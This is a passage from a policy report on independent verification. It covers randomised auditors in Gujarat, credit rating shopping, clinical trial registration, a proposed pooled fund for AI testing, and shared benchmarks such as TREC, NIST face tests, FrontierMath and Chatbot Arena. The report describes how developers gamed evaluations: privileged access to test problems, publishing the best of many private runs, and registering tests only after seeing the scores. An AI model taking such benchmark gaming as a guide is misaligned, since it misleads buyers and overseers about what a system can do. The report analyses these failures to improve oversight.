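Neither reform survived intact. Gujarat's regulator approved the new system in 2012 but had to wait until 2015 for the court's permission. 3ie helped fund the experiment, and its 2019 brief, *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, reports that random assignment and fixed fees began in January 2015 but that the repeat on-site checks had still not started by 2019. Officials gave no reason, but the brief suggests a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors.

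Gujarat left out the part of the tested reforms that could catch a false report, and the experiment is not evidence that the remaining parts work as well alone. J-PAL therefore overstates what happened when it says the regulator has "integrated the tested reforms" into its strategy. Two other Indian states considered the system and changed nothing. In December 2019, large municipalities in Italy regained the right to appoint the head of their audit committee.

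India has since adopted random assignment in national rules, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and in the allocation of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Under the issuer-pays model, the bank or company that sells a security chooses the agency and pays for the rating. Kalkar and colleagues recount that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those ratings until the housing market collapsed.

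Shopping for ratings would inflate them even if every agency were honest. Suppose each of three agencies has a 20% chance of mistakenly giving a risky security the top rating. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The bank then publishes that rating and drops the others. Agencies that use similar methods will tend to make the same mistakes, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 20%.

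Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies from 2011 that suggest self-interest also played a part. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and one by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. A simple difference in method would not explain that pattern. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the size of the gap predicted later downgrades.

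Having investors pay for ratings also creates conflicts of interest. A fund that is allowed to hold only highly rated securities benefits from generous ratings, and an investor who already owns a security does not want it downgraded.

Congress came close to ending issuers' choice of rating agency. A provision of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, known as the Franken Amendment, required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study payment models and a system in which a public body would assign agencies to rate structured products, such as bundles of mortgages. The SEC then had to set up such a system unless it decided that an alternative would serve the public and investors better, according to *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*, a summary by the law firm Chapman.

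The SEC's report of December 2012 discussed three options, which the law firm Orrick lists as an assignment system, changes to an existing SEC programme, and new ways of paying agencies to reward accuracy. The report recommended a meeting to discuss the options rather than choosing one. At that meeting, in May 2013, one panel debated alternatives to issuer-pays (according to the SEC's *Credit Ratings Roundtable* page), but no assignment system followed.

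Congress had made assignment the default but set no deadline for the rule that would create the system, so the proposal could lapse without anyone rejecting it. Vannutelli thinks such reforms are rare because auditors and the organisations they audit both lobby against them. That is plausible here too, but the SEC also had to consider a real difficulty with assignment. It lets an agency give harsh ratings without losing clients, but unless somebody checks the ratings, the agency can also be careless without losing them.

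Smaller changes did go through. In 2008 New York's attorney general got credit rating agencies to agree that issuers would pay for ratings upfront. An agency that is paid before it issues a rating has less to lose from giving a low one, but it may still want the issuer's next contract.

### Naming the main outcome in advance

A tester with no financial interest can still mislead by measuring many things and emphasising whichever looks best. Suppose a drug does nothing, and a trial measures 20 unrelated outcomes. Each has a 2.5% chance of showing a "significant" benefit by luck, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Registration is meant to prevent this by having researchers name one primary outcome in a public register before the results are in, so that readers can judge the trial by that outcome.

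Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance on the government site ClinicalTrials.gov, but none of the earlier ones.

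That clean split is also the study's main weakness, because anything else that changed around 2000 could explain the result. Kaplan and Irvin checked several possibilities:

- Later trials might have compared new drugs with effective older ones, which are harder to beat. But 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo.
- Drug companies might have become less involved. In fact they contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, and their influence would normally favour positive results.
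- Journals might have published more of the disappointing trials. But earlier research had found that 97% of trials this large reached publication anyway.

Another possibility is that later trials set themselves harder goals. Earlier trials often measured something like blood pressure or the width of an artery, which a drug can improve without preventing any heart attacks. Sorting Kaplan and Irvin's list by type of outcome, which takes some judgement, gives these shares of trials that found a benefit:

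| Main outcome | Before 2000 | 2000 and later |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events | 7 of 14 | 1 of 21 |
| Blood pressure, artery width and similar measurements | 10 of 16 | 1 of 4 |

The goals did become harder, but the drop is just as striking among trials that counted deaths and other events. A shortage of good new drugs is harder to rule out, because approvals of heart drugs had been falling since about 1998.

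The best evidence for registration is that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than their main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, nearly half of the later trials could have reported a success, not far from the earlier 57%.

Registration works only if someone compares the published result with the register. *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that a substantial share of trials changed their primary outcome after the study had started, and that these changes, which the register made visible, were associated with reporting a significant result.

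An AI vendor could get around registration more easily than a drug company. A large heart trial takes years, so researchers have to choose which outcome to measure before they know the results. A vendor can run its software on stored records in an afternoon, see the score, and then register the test it has just passed. To prevent that, somebody else would have to hold the test cases until the vendor had committed to a protocol and a software version.

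Registration also doesn't fix a badly designed test. If Epic had announced in advance that it would judge its first sepsis alarm against billing codes, the result would have looked just as good, but hospitals could have objected to that definition of sepsis before buying.

### A pooled fund for AI testing

In their November 2026 paper, Kalkar and colleagues propose to combine the two remedies. Companies that build or use AI would have to pay into a common fund, and a separately governed administrator would hire the independent verification organisations (IVOs) that test their systems:

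1. The administrator collects fees on a sliding scale that takes account of the work involved.
2. IVOs bid for an assessment by submitting a plan of the test they would run.
3. A committee rejects bids that are technically inadequate, then compares the rest on cost or rotates the work among them.
4. The company may object to an IVO that has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but may not pick a different one.
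5. The IVO gets its money for completing agreed stages of the plan, and must document and justify any departure from it. Its pay does not depend on what it finds.

The last rule goes further than the fixed fee that the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions would allow, because the company would no longer decide whether the tester gets another job. It also removes the temptation to report too many faults, since IVOs would earn nothing extra for finding more.

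Kalkar and colleagues draw on several existing bodies, which resemble the proposal only in part.

| Body | Who pays | Who chooses the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees US auditors | Public companies and broker-dealers, through compulsory fees | The company still hires its own auditor; the fees pay for oversight |
| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK regulator that can order a "skilled person" review of a firm | The firm under review | The FCA or the firm |
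| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry | No company is under assessment; committees independent of the funders evaluate the research |

These examples show that compulsory fees and jointly funded research are practical. The central feature of the proposal is that it takes the choice of assessor away from the company, and none of the examples does that in every case. Gujarat is a closer precedent, but there the researchers raised the money for the pool themselves.

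It matters that payments into the pool are compulsory, because a voluntary pool depends on the goodwill of the companies whose products are tested. Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms. The trust cannot return the money, but the board still relies on Meta to add more.

The proposal has weaker repeat checks than the Gujarat experiment. An oversight body would review a random selection of assessments, and a reserve fund would pay for repeat tests, but only in response to documented risks or evidence of a problem. An IVO that ran a poor test but reported it well might therefore never face a repeat test. Setting aside part of the reserve for repeat tests chosen at random would fix this.

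### How far AI testing resembles these cases

Gujarat's auditors measured physical quantities by standard procedures and compared them with legal limits. Some AI tests come close to this. Once hospitals agree on a definition of sepsis and on which scores to count, two competent testers should be able to get the same figure for an alarm's sensitivity. A proctoring test like the one at Twente, where the researchers knew who was cheating, also comes close.

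Document review is harder, because even the barristers in the Irish case often disagreed about which documents were responsive. An accuracy bonus like Gujarat's would reward a reader for agreeing with the second reader, who might be wrong. The most serious risks from frontier models often have no accepted measure. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge this and want IVOs to say so when no reliable method exists.

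Random assignment also needs enough qualified auditors to choose from. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were active in the first year, and more wanted to join the new system than it could use. Many hospitals and universities could test a sepsis alarm, and choosing among them at random would stop a vendor from picking the hospital where its product does best. Epic's first model did much better at some hospitals than at others. But very few organisations can assess a frontier model in depth, so a developer could predict fairly well which one would be assigned.

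Repeat checks should in principle be cheaper for software than for factories. A factory's pollution changes from day to day, but a second tester can run the same version of a program on the same cases and get much the same result, provided the vendor keeps that version available. This works well for automated tests, but repeating METR's study of Anthropic's research would mean another eleven weeks of interviews and work with internal data, and the company might have a new model by then.

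These differences affect whether private auditors are the right answer. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compared nine audit systems in fields such as aviation, finance and nuclear security. Public bodies tended to do more of the work where risks were severe or uncertain, claims were costly to verify and the information was sensitive. The paper recommends that governments take part directly in safety-critical tests of advanced models and leave many security and governance audits to private firms under public oversight. That could require hundreds of government staff in the US or the EU. The comparison describes how industries arrange audits and does not measure which arrangement works best.

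Gujarat's plants also faced a regulator that could shut them down, and the plants that cleaned up were the ones most likely to be punished if they didn't. A university or hospital can put similar pressure on a vendor by refusing to buy a product that fails. An accurate report of poor results under the Illinois audit law will change little unless someone is prepared to act on it.

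## Shared public tests: document search, face recognition and AI leaderboards

In a shared test, many vendors take the same test under rules that none of them wrote. This requires only one good tester, while random assignment requires many qualified auditors. The US standards institute NIST has run shared tests for document search and face recognition. Outsiders also ran two newer tests of AI models, but developers gained influence over both.

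### How TREC tested document search

NIST's Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) is a yearly series of experiments on search technology. From 2006 to 2011 it included a Legal Track on finding documents for lawsuits. Six teams entered in the first year. By 2009 there were 15, ten of them commercial (Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, *Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track*, 2009).

The main exercise that year used 569,034 emails from the collapsed energy company Enron and an invented securities-fraud lawsuit with seven requests for documents. It worked like this:

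1. A senior lawyer took charge of each request and decided what counted as relevant. Each team could normally question that lawyer for up to ten hours.
2. Each team sorted the whole collection into relevant and not relevant, by any method it liked.
3. The organisers grouped the emails by which teams had selected them and drew a random sample from every group, including the emails that no team had selected.
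4. Outside reviewers judged the sample. They were 48 volunteers, most of them law students, and staff from two document-review firms.
5. Teams could appeal against judgements they thought wrong, and the senior lawyer decided.

The organisers sampled every group, so the test avoided the blind spot of an elusion test. They considered the results for one request unreliable because hardly anyone had appealed. For each of the other six requests, the table gives the result with the best balance of recall and precision.

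| Subject of the request | Best team | Recall | Precision | Recall of the other entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | University of Waterloo | 78% | 91% | 17–49% |
| Deals under one accounting rule | University of Waterloo | 67% | 88% | 58% |
| Financial forecasts | University of Waterloo | 87% | 69% | 3–59% |
| Destroying or keeping documents | H5 | 76% | 84% | 20–31% |
| Energy schedules and bids | Equivio | 46% | 92% | 29–67% |
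| Fantasy football and gambling | University of Waterloo | 76% | 91% | 48–77% |

Only four of the 24 entries reached 70% on both measures. Waterloo, which used machine learning, had two. H5, a company whose linguists and lawyers write detailed search rules, had one. The fourth came from a law firm and its technology partner on the football request, which was probably the easiest. That team found only 20% of the relevant emails on two harder requests.

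Individual figures were imprecise. The true value behind Waterloo's 78% could plausibly have been anywhere from 48% to 100%. Waterloo's good results on four different requests are better evidence than its result on any single request.

The track also tested keyword search, using terms that lawyers had negotiated without trying them on the documents. Grossman and Cormack report average recall of 57% in 2006, 22% in 2007 and 24% in 2008. The drop probably reflects a change in sampling rather than worse searches. Oard and Webber (2013), in *Information Retrieval for E-Discovery*, explain that in the first year reviewers judged only documents that the competing systems had ranked very highly, and that later samples went deeper. Deeper samples include relevant documents that every system had ranked low, which lowers measured recall.

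### How neutral the track was

Appeals gave an advantage to teams that put in the effort. On the request about prepaid deals, Waterloo challenged 95% of the judgements it disagreed with and won 98% of those appeals. The University of Pittsburgh challenged none of its 777 disagreements. Teams that appealed more had larger score increases, though Hedin and colleagues point out that a team that understood the request well would do well at both searching and appealing.

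In 2010 the organisers stopped showing the senior lawyers the teams' written arguments. Oard and Webber report that the success rate of appeals fell from 78% to 38%. The lawyers may have missed important passages that the teams would have pointed out, or the teams may have unduly swayed them in 2009. It is similarly unclear whether the expert in the Redgrave study who changed ten answers after reading the software's reasoning was correcting mistakes or being swayed.

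Measured recall was probably also a little too high for every team, because no team had a reason to appeal when a reviewer wrongly rejected an email that none of them had found.

The organisers had ties to the contestants. Two of the four coordinators in 2009 worked for search companies, and one of them, Bruce Hedin, worked for H5. He took no part in H5's entry, and the company's team could contact him about the track only through channels open to everyone. Gordon Cormack of Waterloo and Maura Grossman became coordinators in 2010.

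These ties are less worrying because the track released its documents and relevance judgements, so both outsiders and insiders could check its work. Grossman and Cormack reread judgements that senior lawyers had overturned in 2009 and concluded that the lawyers had broken their own guidelines in about 5% of those decisions.

### Borrowed results

Participants agreed in writing to limits on how they could publicise their results. ArnoldIT's *The TREC 2011 Results and Predictive Whatevers* (2012) quotes the track's 2011 report, which says the agreement forbids claims that one participant's system is generally better than another's. The report adds that "efficacy must be interpreted in light of effort". Six teams spent ten hours or less reviewing documents in a round, while the vendor Recommind spent 150 hours in one round and 500 in another, so differences in their scores would partly reflect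 staffing.

Recommind publicised its 2011 results early anyway, and related documents reached the court in *Da Silva Moore*. *TREC Document Review Project* (Nelson, 2012) quotes a trade-press report that TREC then asked the company to stay out of the 2012 track. Recommind's head of marketing replied that the company had not decided whether to take part. The trade press described Recommind's results as mixed.

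TREC had even less control over vendors that had never entered. Some of them relabelled old search products as technology-assisted review and cited the track in support. But the track had tested particular teams on particular requests. Most teams did poorly, with recall as low as 3%, and Waterloo's results were not evidence that a different method would work. Grossman and Cormack wrote in 2020 that nobody had independently evaluated the commercial products whose vendors claimed to use a method like theirs.

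### Why the track ended, and what replaced it

The appeals made the 2009 test more accurate but also slow. According to Oard and Webber, the final judgements were not ready for TREC's November conference in any of the three years the exercise ran, and the organisers dropped the exercise. A simpler one ran in 2011. TREC then announced that it would not run a Legal Track in 2012 because there was not enough time to write the requests and prepare the right answers. The organisers and many of the reviewers were volunteers.

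The 2011 report called for better outside evaluation, according to a passage quoted by the e-discovery vendor CloudNine. The Electronic Discovery Institute, a non-profit, tried a more realistic approach using millions of documents from real cases. It generally planned to destroy each collection afterwards to protect confidential material, so nobody could recheck the results. NIST hosted a related TREC track, Total Recall, in 2015 and 2016.

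Nothing comparable exists for generative review. The Redgrave study compared two products from one vendor. *Beyond the Bar*, an earlier study of GPT-4 on a live legal matter, came from Relativity and the data company Redgrave Data. ComplexDiscovery's *On a 100 document responsiveness test model price did not predict accuracy* describes a test by Decover, which sells the review system it tested. Each study may be accurate, but none lets a lawyer compare competing products under the same rules.

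Reusing TREC's material would be cheap, but the emails and many of the answers have been public for over a decade, and language models have probably been trained on some of them. A new test would need confidential documents, and somebody would have to pay lawyers to judge them.

*There is no free benchmark* (Guha, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why nobody has volunteered. Vendors have the money but want to look good. Law firms know how lawyers use the tools but gain an edge over competitors by keeping their findings private. Academics often can't get access to the products or pay for enough expert graders.

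Without a shared test, conflicting error rates for legal research tools are hard to compare. An academic study found that a Thomson Reuters tool gave false information in response to 33% of the study's queries. The company replied that its internal tests had found an error rate of about 10%. It had not published its questions, so outsiders could not tell whether they were easier than the study's, more typical of lawyers' work, or both.

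### Face recognition: the vendor hands over the software

NIST has more control over its face recognition tests because it runs the software itself. A developer submits a compiled program that follows NIST's technical rules, and NIST tests it on its own computers with government photographs that developers never see, such as visa pictures and police mugshots. Testing is free, NIST limits how often a developer can submit, and it publishes the results under the developer's name. The US government funds the tests, including through agencies such as the FBI that use face recognition and want to know which products work.

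Some of the tests are one-to-one, such as checking whether a traveller matches a passport, and others are one-to-many, such as searching a police database for a suspect. NIST's 2018 report on searches covered 127 programs. The best failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of searches, compared with 4% in 2014. If vendors had claimed the same improvement themselves, buyers would have had to trust them.

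The most influential report came in December 2019. Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of NIST tested 189 programs from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of 8 million people. They looked mainly at false matches, in which a program identifies two different people as the same person. In one-to-one tests, many programs made 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. With a hundredfold difference, a program that wrongly accepts one impostor in 100,000 in one group would accept one in 1,000 in another.

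The differences between programs mattered as much as the overall pattern. Some programs developed in Asia showed no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that training data plays a part, although NIST did not study the cause. Some of the most accurate programs also had the smallest gaps. An industry average would not have shown that a buyer could avoid much of the problem by choosing carefully.

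NIST now publishes false-match rates by sex, age and region of birth for individual programs. Regulators can use these figures too, as the Federal Trade Commission did against IntelliVision. It is harder to say how much publication led vendors to improve, because the underlying technology was also advancing quickly.

The tests have limits. They are voluntary, and Amazon, which was selling face recognition to police, did not take part in the 2019 study. A vendor can also submit a different version from the one it sells. Most of the photographs come from official settings in which the person faces the camera, so a good score is weak evidence of how well a system handles blurred security footage. In January 2020 police in Detroit wrongly arrested Robert Williams after a search that used a poor still from a shop's camera. NIST also cannot test how a police officer treats the list of possible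 matches.

### FrontierMath: a sponsor with the answers

Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of unpublished and extremely difficult mathematics problems. Models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%.

Epoch had not told many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems that OpenAI was paying for the work. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. A brief acknowledgement of OpenAI's support appeared when the company announced o3, and the details came out in January 2025 after complaints online. Epoch said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and admitted it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. Epoch had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the material.

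There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke that agreement. But a developer that has seen a test can benefit without training on it, for example by choosing the model version or settings that do best on that kind of problem, and OpenAI's competitors did not have that opportunity.

Epoch disclosed the arrangement in more detail and set aside about 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Comparing a model's scores on these problems with its scores on the rest can reveal cheating, but only on a large scale. If a model's true success rate were 25% on both the 50 problems and 250 others, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 13 points, so a smaller unfair advantage might go unnoticed.

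Epoch also ran its own tests, and in April 2025 it found that the released version of o3 solved about 10% of the problems. OpenAI had got its 25% with an earlier version of the model, probably with more computing power, and on a somewhat different set of problems, so the difference doesn't prove cheating. But it shows why buyers need a result from someone who tests the product they can use.

By September 2026, the concern about unfair access mattered less for Tier 4, the hardest section. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, up from a best score of about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025, and that Epoch had declared it saturated. At launch, Epoch had withheld 20 of the 48 problems from OpenAI. If the revised version kept a similar split, the model must have solved nearly all the withheld problems too. However, a saturated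 test can no longer rank the best models, and someone has to pay for a harder one.

### Chatbot Arena: choosing the best of many

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by popular vote. A user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into scores like those used to rate chess players. Users keep writing new questions, so developers cannot simply train a model to memorise the answers.

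*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, reported that a few large developers had gained another advantage by privately testing many versions of a model and publishing only the score of the one they chose. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Guha and colleagues add that the version Meta used on the Arena was not the one it released to the public. The version Meta used ranked second, while the public version ranked 32nd when the Arena added it.

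Private testing raises scores even when all the versions are equally good. With about 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents, chance moves a model's score by around 10 points in either direction (one standard deviation). A developer that tests several versions and keeps the highest score gains, on average:

| Equally good versions tested | Average gain from picking the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
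| 2 | 6 points |
| 5 | 12 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |

A model with a 20-point lead over another wins about 53% of votes between the two, so users would barely notice the difference. But 20 points can move a model several places in the ranking when the leading models have similar scores. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model and, by chance, got scores 17 points apart.

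New votes can correct this. If the site discards the private votes and restarts the count at release, the gain disappears. If it keeps them and collects nine times as many new ones, a 20-point gain shrinks to two points.

Even with fresh votes, a developer would still benefit from learning what voters like. The 27 versions presumably differed, and a developer could pick the one whose tone or length pleased users most. More data also makes it easier to tailor a model to the site. The paper estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had together received about 30%.

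The Arena's operators replied that they had announced their policy on pre-release testing in 2024, that any developer could submit as many models as it wished, and that listing models nobody could use would be pointless. But a small laboratory can't afford to build 27 versions, even if the offer was open to everyone. The operators could also have published how many versions each developer had tested without ranking those versions.

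Several researchers on the paper worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the result too. Anyone can repeat the calculation above, so it doesn't depend on their motives.

The Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2025 its operators formed a company, raised $100 million from investors and began selling evaluations to AI developers. The company now ranks some of its own customers, as credit rating agencies do.

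### Which safeguards mattered

The four tests differed in several ways at once, so they can't show exactly how much each safeguard contributed.

| | TREC Legal Track | NIST face tests | FrontierMath | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden from developers | The right answers | Photographs and answers | Most problems, but not from OpenAI | Future questions |
| Who runs the system | Each team | NIST | Epoch or the developer | The Arena |
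| Main inequality | Hours of work | Little, among those who enter | OpenAI's access | Private tests and data |
| Main funding | NIST and volunteers | US government | OpenAI, for the problems | Research support, then investors |

Hidden data was necessary but not enough. Nobody could see the Arena's questions in advance, yet developers could still choose their best score. FrontierMath's problems were hidden from almost everyone, but one of the companies it tested had access to them. That was arguably worse than publishing the problems, which would have let competitors study them too.

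Equal access mattered more in the two AI tests than in TREC, where all teams could ask for the lawyers' time but some did far more work. NIST's approach removes that difference in effort by running everyone's software without the vendor's staff. This suits a product that works by itself, such as a face matcher or a sepsis alarm, but it suits document review less well because buyers also need to test the lawyers' instructions and corrections.

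Publishing every result is probably the simplest way to guard against developers picking the best of many attempts. It requires no new data, only a rule that a developer cannot withdraw a result after seeing it. NIST's limit on submissions also helps, because it leaves developers fewer attempts to choose from.

Stable public funding let NIST keep its face tests going and add an expensive study of demographic differences, though funding alone did not make a test accurate. TREC's Legal Track also had NIST's support, but it ended when volunteers could not prepare the material in time. A lasting test of document review, exam proctoring or sepsis alarms would need a budget for the people who supply the right answers, whether lawyers reading emails, students paid to cheat or doctors reviewing patients' records.
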